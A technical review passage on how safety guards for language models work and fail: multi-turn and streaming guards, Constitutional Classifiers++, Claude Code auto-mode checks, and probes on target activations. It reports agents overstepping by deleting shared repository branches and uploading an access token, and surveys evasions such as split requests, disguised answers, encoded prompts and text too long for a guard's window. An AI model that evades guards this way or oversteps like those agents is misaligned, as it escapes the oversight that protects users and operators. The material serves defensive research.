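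Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes a lot of computation. Over $n$ turns of equal length, a guard that does this processes $n(n+1)/2$ turns in total, or 55 for a ten-turn conversation. *Defensive M2S* (2026) trains guards on conversations condensed into a single prompt. Its best version caught 93.8% of attacks in a set of multi-turn conversations, 38.9 percentage points more than the baseline, and processed 173 tokens per conversation instead of 3,231. Recall, the share of attacks caught, doesn't measure false alarms, which may also have risen.

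A guard that reads a long history can also miss the one message that matters. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a detector scores every run of $W$ consecutive user messages and keeps the highest score. The detector judges each message alone when $W = 1$ and the whole history at once when $W$ is large enough. It leaves out the assistant's turns, so it could still misread a user's "yes" to the assistant's question.

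Guards that see the full conversation differ in how well they use it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) measured how often guards ranked a harmful conversation above a harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. On conversations written by people, Qwen3Guard scored 0.997 and a small version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695.

### Answers without their prompts: Constitutional Classifiers++

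A guard that reads only a model's answer can't tell whether "Yes, that amount is enough" refers to flour or to poison. Anthropic ran into this problem with its Constitutional Classifiers, guards trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version used separate guards for prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%.

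*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of that design. Testers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts spread through a longer text, and the target would put them back together. They could also get the target to word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. The second weakness is a pure interpretation gap, because the target had seen the prompt needed to understand the answer and the output guard had not.

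Many disguised answers are readable without the prompt, so missing context was only part of the problem. The disguises also made the target model less useful. On a set of hard science questions, one method lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The researchers worry that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

#### Judging the whole exchange

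Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier. It classifies the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the target generates it, always with the prompt included. To save compute, it reuses its computations on text it has already processed.

Paid testers then tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the old design and two in about 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate per query.

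That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context. The exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output guard was a smaller model, so the improvement could come from the stronger model, the added context, or both. The numbers are also small enough that, if the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about one time in four. However, special training can't explain the improvement, because the researchers used their standard input guard as the exchange classifier without changing how they trained it.

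#### Combining a probe with a separate guard

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old design, so the researchers built a cascade in which a cheap guard screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate guard. A flag from the cheap guard leads only to another check, so that guard can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

In the final system, the cheap guard is a linear probe on the target's own activations. At each token $t$ it estimates the probability of harm as

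$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top \psi_t + b),$$

where $\psi_t$ contains activations from the target's layers, $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ again turns the result into a probability. The target computes those activations from everything it has received so far, so the probe has no shortage of context. It also costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

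The probe was hard to train because each label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe has to give scores before the exchange ends. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for their harmless opening towards 50%. The researchers gave more weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so a low score on the opening added little to the training loss. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't raise an alarm.

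The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{guard}}.$$

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe and a separate guard together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Scores from two separate guards were more alike than scores from the probe and a separate guard, which suggests that the probe makes somewhat different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate guards did.

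| System | Computing cost (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

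The drop in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. Part of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software rather than the cascade.

Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design, it refused only 0.073% of production requests. The final system refused requests slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade without a probe. The rates come from different deployments and include refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

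In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. Expert testers outside the bounty programme had found such methods against the cascade without a probe. These results date from January 2026 and cover one narrow group of topics, so they are weak evidence of how the design would handle other topics, such as harassment.

### Answers that the target has not finished

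A guard can wait for the complete answer or judge it during generation. OpenAI's guard software waits by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes showing text immediately as faster but less safe. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, users may receive inappropriate text before the guard finishes checking it.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard judges every token as the target produces it, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). An answer that starts with "Scammers usually" could go on to warn people or to instruct them, and the guard has to give a verdict before it receives the rest. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes both misses and false alarms to this missing text. The target hasn't written the rest yet either, so it has the same text as the guard at that moment, but the user will eventually read a longer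 answer than the one the guard had when it gave that verdict.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested both 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3Guard. On texts of about 256 words, the streaming version missed 15.4% of unsafe texts, compared with 12.1% for the version that judges complete text. The streaming version also had a higher false-alarm rate, 21.5% compared with about 15%. The two versions also differ in design, so incomplete text may not account for the whole difference.

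One remedy is to check larger units of text. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that judges whole sentences and releases only those it has approved. The guard in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) instead estimates whether a partial answer will become unsafe. It missed fewer unsafe responses than a comparable guard that tries to locate the point where a response becomes unsafe.

### Text longer than the guard's window

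Most guards have a fixed window of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, according to *HaloGuard 1.0*. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard accepts 128,000, so short windows are a design choice. The table gives the documented limits of three others. The Microsoft figure comes from an older preview page and may have changed.

| Guard | Limit | What happens to longer text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | Meta recommends splitting it and checking the pieces in parallel |
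| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters per call | The service returns an error |
| Google Model Armor, prompt-injection filter | 65,536 tokens | If the filter finds nothing, it reports that it skipped the check |

The first limit comes from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the second from Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* and the third from Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* once gave its limit as 2,000 tokens and warned that detection became less accurate beyond that, with no error to alert the application. Google raised the limit to 10,000 in July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Model Armor now reports explicitly when it skips text, which is safer, but only if the application doesn't treat "skipped" as "safe". It also skips files larger than 4 MB, but has no token limit when it checks text in real-time streaming mode.

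Truncating a long input can remove the text that the guard should judge. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard whose default encoder keeps only 256 tokens. In one test, the guard had to judge whether an answer agreed with a retrieved passage, and the passage came first in the input. Truncation removed the question and answer from more than 60% of inputs between 257 and 1,000 tokens long, and from every longer input. The guard still performed at about chance level after the researchers removed the limit, because its method was too coarse for the task.

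HaloGuard avoids truncating long text by scanning it in overlapping windows, and it flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. With a 4,096-token window that advances by half its length, a 10,000-token text takes about four passes. The overlap keeps most sentences intact, but if two parts of a request are many pages apart, no single window contains both.

Like checking several normalized versions of a text, splitting adds chances for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags each harmless piece with probability $f$, independently of the others, it flags a text of $N$ pieces with probability

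$$1 - (1 - f)^N.$$

At $f = 1\%$, a text of 20 pieces has an 18% chance of setting off a false alarm.

### When more context misleads the guard

Giving the guard the full context only partly solves the problem. Chen and colleagues placed short safe and unsafe passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guards at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Recall of unsafe passages fell by an average of 50 percentage points, while the guards approved nearly as many safe passages as before. Llama Guard 3 8B's recall fell from 66% to 15%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had the smallest drop, from 84% to 69%.

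To test whether length itself was the cause, the researchers filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage. Average recall fell only from 85% to 68%, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless. They also measured attention, the weight a network gives to each earlier token as it computes its verdict. In six guards, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell three- to fivefold as the harmless text grew.

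The guards then checked long texts in pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the length of the text. The average F1 score of six guards rose from 64.9 to 82.0, but splitting used more tokens. The test favours splitting because each unsafe passage made sense on its own. Splitting might make guards worse at judging a request that depends on something said 10,000 words earlier.

Much shorter additions can also change verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five harmless Wikipedia passages on related subjects. Many assistants add retrieved passages like these to a user's question. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed. Adding more than one passage had little further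 effect.

Some of this may be ordinary instability, since even a change of spacing reversed verdicts in the October 2026 agent-guard study. A guard that starts out mostly right will also go from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, even if its verdicts change at random. But the miss rate on requests rose by about seven percentage points, which is a problem for the operator whatever the cause. Prompting the guards to reason harder, or warning them about the added passages, made only a marginal difference.

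### Tool calls without the task

A command to delete a folder may be exactly what the user asked for or a serious mistake. Anthropic faced this problem in Claude Code, its programming agent, which has an "auto mode" where a guard approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* compares three versions of the guard's input:

- With tool calls alone, the guard had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.
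- With the user's messages as well, it could check an action against the request.
- With the agent's own messages and the tools' results added, it did worse on a test of agents that overstepped their instructions.

Anthropic chose the second version. It suspects that the longest input was harder to read and let the agent's explanations influence the verdict. Leaving out tool results also keeps the guard from seeing instructions planted in a web page. But if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the guard can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

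The guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. Those are judgement errors, so they would probably persist even if the guard had the same context as the agent.

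Anthropic later gave the guard more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Sending code to a repository can be routine or a leak, depending on who can read it, and the command alone may not show which. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that this added context was the main change after Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the guard with synthetic attacks. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

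### Text that changes after the check

A guard may approve a user's request before the target fetches the web page the request mentions. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that a guard configured through that interface does not evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments of tool calls. An application that relied on this guard alone would pass the fetched page to the target unchecked.

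Agents create more of these openings because they build files and commands as they work. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can write files inside its project without a check, since the user can review and undo those edits. A harmless-looking file may become dangerous only when the agent runs it. Anthropic therefore instructs the guard to judge such a file's contents when the agent runs it, and to work out any command that a script would build.

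When one agent delegates part of its work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so a guard that monitored only the second agent would treat the task as authorised. Anthropic runs a check at the handover, while it is still clear that an agent chose the task. Another check reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first agent. Anthropic gives no separate error rates for these two checks.

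Summaries, translations and stored memories could cause similar problems. A summary might drop the words that marked an instruction as a quotation, or an assistant might save a note that is harmless in one conversation but misleading in the next. These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little evidence for them, because none of the experiments above compared a guard's verdicts on text before and after it was summarized, translated or saved to memory.

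The incidents Anthropic describes don't fill that gap, because Anthropic attributes them to agents taking too much initiative. In one, an agent deleted branches of a shared code repository, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token. Cunningham and colleagues come closer, reporting that bugs in the software around their classifiers sometimes created effective jailbreaks. They don't explain the bugs, so altered text is only one possible cause.

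### How predictions 3 and 4 fare

Prediction 3, that a guard with less context makes more errors, is too simple. Anthropic's comparison for Claude Code comes closest to the fair test because it varied the guard's input, and the intermediate amount of context worked best. Removing the user's messages reduced misses but increased false alarms. A better prediction is that a guard makes more errors when it lacks the context that settles what a message means or whether an action is permitted. Unrelated text can do as much harm as missing text, and an operator may not know in advance which context the guard will need.

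Prediction 4, that harmful meaning escapes detection when text changes after the check, has good support where a target or program assembles the final version. Cunningham and colleagues found that split requests that passed the input guard often became detectable once the target began reassembling them in its answer. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's tests of tool calls also support the prediction. It remains untested for summaries, translations and stored memory.

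## Should the guard share the target model's weights?

A guard that uses the target's own weights should interpret text much as the target does. It may also add little computation, because the target already does most of what the guard needs. The main worry is shared failure, where one input defeats both systems because of something they have in common. All three points depend on exactly what the guard and the target share.

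### Five designs

- An unrelated guard comes from a different model family. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, a fine-tuned Gemma model, would be unrelated to a target from the Claude family.
- A guard from the same base model starts as a copy of the model that the target also came from. Llama Guard 3 is a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and ShieldGemma comes from Gemma 2, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).
- The target can be its own judge. The application sends it the text with an instruction to decide whether the text is safe.
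- An adapter or output layer is a small trained part that developers add to the target, leaving its original weights unchanged.
- A probe uses the activations that the target computes while it processes the message.

A guard can share a base model with some targets and not others. Llama Guard 3 shares one with an assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, but not with Claude. A shared base doesn't guarantee equal ability. *ReasoningShield* (2025) notes that Llama Guard 4 comes from a pruned version of Llama 4 Scout. Pruning removes parts of a network, so the guard may have lost some of the full model's ability to interpret inputs.

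The HTML cases involved three different things that a check can share with the system it protects: the parser, the context and the parsed tree. For language models, the nearest equivalents are the weights, the text the model receives and the activations.

| Design | Weights | Context | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated guard | Different | The same only if the application supplies it | Different |
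| Guard from the same base | Same origin, changed by fine-tuning | The same only if the application supplies it | Different |
| Target as its own judge | Same | Same text at best, plus an instruction | Depends on where the instruction goes |
| Adapter | Same, plus a small addition | The same only if the application supplies it | Different from the first adapted layer onwards |
| Output layer | Same up to the added layer | Same | Same up to the added layer |
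| Probe | Same | Same | Same |

Language models usually compute each token's activations from that token and the ones before it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) put an instruction to judge the text before the text itself, which changed every activation that followed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) put the instruction after the text, so the text's activations stayed the same.

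A probe is the closest equivalent to setHTML, which checks the same tree that the browser displays. But activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, unlike a tree in which a link is labelled as a link, so the probe has to learn what they mean and can get it wrong.

### How adapters and output layers work

Much of a network's work consists of multiplying lists of numbers by large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in a matrix $W$ directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to make an adapter, leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

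$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ at 4,096 by 8 and $A$ at 8 by 4,096, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. NVIDIA built its Aegis guards by applying LoRA to Llama Guard, not to a target model.

An operator can keep one copy of the target in memory and switch the adapter on for verdicts and off for answers. This saves memory but little computation, because the adapter changes the activations and the text has to go through the adapted layers again.

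Developers can avoid most of that second pass by adding the trained part at the end of the network. *ShieldHead* adds a classification layer that takes a dialogue model's last activations as input. This layer runs beside the one that chooses the next token, so it can classify text while the model is still generating it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead retrained a copy of a Claude model's final layer to answer "harmful" or "not". They kept the original layer for ordinary answers, so training the guard could not make the target model worse.

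### How a probe works

Let $x_j$ be the activations for token $j$ at one layer, and $n$ the number of tokens in the prompt. The simplest kind of probe gives each token a score $s_j$ and averages the scores:

$$s_j = w^\top x_j + b, \qquad p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j\right).$$

The developers train only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. They run labelled prompts through the target, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. The function $\sigma$ turns the average into a probability, as before.

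Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful passage scores 5 and each harmless token scores −1. If the passage takes up 100 tokens of a 200-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probability of harm is 88%. With the same passage in a 10,000-token prompt, the average is −0.94 and the probability is 28%.

One remedy is a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token:

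$$m_j = 0.5\,s_j + 0.5\,m_{j-1}.$$

The probe keeps the highest value of $m_j$, so harmless text elsewhere can't hide the passage. But three harmless tokens in a row that each happen to score 5 would raise the moving average from −1 to 4.25. A very long prompt is quite likely to contain a short run like that, which causes a false alarm.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token when averaging across them. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes this weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

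### Reading other languages with the target's activations

If a target and its guard share a reading, the guard should do well in the languages that the target understands. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, tested this with a small classifier on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. They first looked for a layer where a sentence and its translation have similar activations. For English sentences with activations $e_i$ and translations with activations $l_i$, they scored each layer by

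$$U = \text{mean}_i \cos(e_i, l_i) - \text{mean}_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A high $U$ means translations resemble each other more than random pairs of sentences do. For ordinary languages, $U$ peaked at layer 57 of 81.

Verma and colleagues then took 2,800 English prompts, translated them into many languages and trained the classifier on about half of those languages. It classified 86% of prompts correctly in 53 ordinary languages and 73% in 20 artificial ones made by encoding English. It scored 82% on translated prompts in languages it had not been trained on. PolyGuard, a separate guard they fine-tuned on the same training languages, scored 75%.

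Verma and colleagues also asked the target to judge whether film reviews in each language were positive or negative. The classifier generally detected harm better in the languages where the target did well on this test. This is useful in a guard, because the guard will be weakest mainly where the target is weak too. But in some languages the classifier detected harm fairly well even though the target's judgements of reviews were close to guesses. The activations may contain meaning that the target can't use in its answers, or the classifier may have learned superficial signs of harm.

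The accuracy figures are also a poor measure of false alarms. One baseline that flagged almost nothing scored near zero on nine of the 13 text collections, so those nine must consist almost entirely of harmful prompts. A guard that flagged everything would have scored nearly 100% on them. On the four collections that mix harmful and harmless text, the original PolyGuard scored about 1.5 to 3 percentage points higher than the classifier.

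The choice of layer also mattered. On those four mixed collections, accuracy averaged 73% at layer 57, 64% at layer 10 and 59% at the last layer. Designs such as *ShieldHead* that use the last layer may therefore lose accuracy. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that probes on Claude worked well right up to the last layer, so the best layer may depend on the model.

The same method worked on images and speech. It detected 95% of harmful image-question pairs, including pairs that were harmful only in combination. It failed almost completely only on images containing encoded text, where it caught 0.4%, while Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate guard, caught 98.8%. That failure is dangerous only if the target can read such images.

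### Encodings that only the target has learned

An unrelated guard is at its greatest disadvantage when only the target has learned an encoding, which can happen when a provider lets customers fine-tune its models. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) compared four defences on versions of Llama 3.1 70B that had learned such encodings. The table gives the range across seven encodings.

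| Defence | Harmful encoded prompts caught |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0–0.2% |
| Separate Claude model as judge | 46–100% |
| Fine-tuned target as its own judge | 87–100% |
| Probe on the target's activations | 97–100% |

The target's lead over the separate judge in the hardest case suggests that knowing the encoding helped. But the researchers had told both judges to reject encoded messages, so either could have flagged a prompt without decoding it. All the encoded test prompts were harmful, so the probe could have treated the encoding itself as a sign of harm, as an early version of HaloGuard did with Chinese characters.

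A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on encoded prompts, even though it read the activations of a target model that could decode them. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved the probe greatly. Sharing the target's activations gave the probe access to information about what the prompts meant, but it still needed encoded training examples to learn to use that information.

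### Very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which accepts prompts of about a million tokens. The probes had to detect requests for help with cyberattacks without blocking ordinary programming or legitimate security work. For comparison, the researchers prompted Flash itself and two other Gemini models to judge the same text. They trained all but one of the probes in the table only on short prompts.

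| Guard for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Misses, short attacks | Misses, very long prompts | Misses, reworded attacks | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash as its own judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 0.2% | 14.8% |
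| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Moving-average probe | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The averaging probe missed almost every attack in a very long prompt, even though it had the target's full context and activations. The selected probe used the same kind of activations and missed only 3%, so the problem was how the averaging probe combined the scores, not that the target had failed to pick out the request from the other text. The moving-average probe fixed that problem but flagged three quarters of harmless security conversations.

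No guard was best on every test. The selected probe missed about as many short attacks as Flash did, but it missed twice as many of the attacks that another model had reworded to look natural. Many of the measurements have wide margins of error, and the models are now several generations old. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

These experiments support the claim that a target's activations contain a good interpretation of the text. They are weaker evidence that sharing the target's weights matters in itself, because the shared guards often used larger models than the separate ones did. A large unrelated model might interpret the text equally well. The fairest comparison in the table is between Flash and Pro, but it is inconclusive. Flash missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms, so the two may differ only in their decision thresholds.

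### How much sharing saves

Kramár and colleagues point out that checking everything with a second, comparably capable model can double the cost of running the target. Smaller guards cost less, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet still adds about 25%.

Sharing weights saves little computation if the target model has to process the whole text again. The large savings come from reusing its activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a Gemini judge. Verma and colleagues timed their classifier at 0.04 seconds on a test set that took DuoGuard, the fastest separate guard, 4.85 seconds and Llama Guard 3 about 87 seconds. The 0.04 seconds excludes the time the target needs to compute the activations, which is fair when the target will process the prompt anyway.

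Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the accuracy of guards that use different amounts of computation. They trained the guards on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons, and tested them on disguised requests. The amounts of computation below are percentages of the target's own. Most of the figures for shared guards are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's details confidential.

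| Guard built on the target | Extra computation | Separate guards with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.1% | None: worse than the smallest guard, which cost 0.6% |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the guards that cost 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the guards that cost 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | The guard that cost 25% |

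There is therefore a strong case that sharing the target's weights makes a guard cheaper when the guard is a probe or an output layer. Anthropic's deployed design with a probe, for example, costs far less to run than its earlier classifiers did. The case doesn't extend to guards in which the target model rereads every message to judge it. Training can also be expensive. Kramár and colleagues found that training an attention probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

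### Separate programs can fail together

Software engineers have long debated whether separate systems fail independently. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. If the versions make different mistakes, two correct ones can outvote a faulty third.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 separately written versions of a program failed independently. The results, presented in 1985, showed that versions failed together more often than independence would predict. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, programmers often made similar errors, so extra versions may add some reliability but won't multiply it. Supporters of multi-version programming objected,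 and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed the work.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical systems need. Guards are far less reliable, but their independence is also hard to test. If two guards each missed 1% of harmful prompts independently, a test with 10,000 harmful prompts would produce only about one joint miss.

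Language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of one program, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with this again. If the same model writes all the versions, they may share even more faults than versions written by separate human teams.

### Do related language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

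Related models agreed only modestly more often. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Unrelated models therefore still showed most of the above-chance agreement.

Accuracy sometimes affected agreement more than sharing a developer did. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than average models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Replacing a weak guard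 with a more accurate one may therefore also make the guard's mistakes more like the target's.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Similarity can also make a judge lenient. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5 7B, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, though Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. An output guard could be similarly lenient when it judges a close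 relative's answers.

None of these tests had models judge whether a prompt was harmful, so they give only indirect evidence about guards. Kim and colleagues' main measure is also hard to apply to guards. It compares which wrong answers two models choose, but a guard that misses a harmful prompt can give only one wrong verdict. An operator instead needs to know how often two checks miss the same prompt.

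### Calculating joint misses

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the miss rates of two checks, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The share of harmful prompts that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each check misses 10% of the cases it should catch and the misses are independent, both checks miss 1% of those cases. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$. At a correlation of 1, the second check adds nothing, and both miss the same 10%.

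An operator can estimate this correlation from the two checks' verdicts. Goel and colleagues build on an earlier measure called error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the checks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Two independent checks that each classify 90% of harmful prompts correctly would match on 82% of them. If they match on 91% instead, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. When the two miss rates are equal, $\kappa$ equals $\rho$.

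The second check can be the target's own refusal. Suppose the target fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests, and a guard built on it misses 5%. If the two failures have a correlation of 0.5, about 3.8% of harmful requests get past both. The target would answer roughly three quarters of the harmful requests its guard missed, compared with 10% of harmful requests overall.

An unrelated guard that missed 20% would do better than the related guard if its misses were independent of the target's failures to refuse, because only 2% would get past both. At a correlation of 0.3, 5.6% would get past both, and the related guard would do better despite its higher correlation. The choice depends on both the miss rates and this correlation, which none of the experiments above measured.

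A guard that shares the target's weights may not simply repeat the target's failures. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so a probe may detect harm in requests that the target would answer. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the selected probe and Flash as its own judge used the same weights but had different weaknesses. The probe missed 2.4% of a set of known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. The probe missed 26% of conversations that gradually became malicious, while Flash missed 14%.

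The case for an unrelated guard is stronger when someone may have tampered with the target. A customer who fine-tunes a model could also train it to give false verdicts, so Youstra and colleagues classify the model's judgements of its own input as untrusted. Their probe worked across several fine-tuned versions, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew about it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not run such tests either, and they warn that a probe could be less robust under direct attack because it is part of the model being attacked.

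### Retraining and access

A probe works only with activations from the model it was trained on. If the provider replaces the target, the same activation values may represent different things, making the old probe's scores unreliable. Adapters and output layers have the same problem. A target that acts as its own judge needs no retraining, but its verdicts may change with every update, so the operator must still retest it.

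Training a new probe can be quick, since Verma and colleagues started from only 2,800 prompts, but making it reliable takes more work. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points because the results varied, then chose one using separate data. Developers also have to set a new threshold and measure false alarms again. Smaller updates may be easier, since Youstra and colleagues' probe kept working on some fine-tuned versions it hadn't been trained on.

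A guard that doesn't share the target's weights can stay in place when the target changes. But if the new target can interpret text that the old one could not, dangerous gaps between the guard and the target may increase without anyone noticing.

A company's access to the target model may determine its choice of guard before accuracy does. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its weights or activations. It can use an unrelated guard or prompt the target as a judge, but it can't train a probe unless the provider gives it access to the activations. Verma and colleagues describe their method as unusable with closed models, which is true for outsiders, but Google and Anthropic can use probes on their own closed models because they have the activations.

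Outside auditors and regulators face the same barrier. They can test an independent guard themselves but may have to rely on the provider's claims about how well a probe works. Even the cost figures are hard to check when the model's design is confidential.

A separate guard or a prompted judge can also follow different rules for different customers. A bank and a hospital could use the same judge with different written policies. A probe learns one policy from its training labels, so each new policy may need new labels and another probe.

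### Combining a shared guard with a separate one

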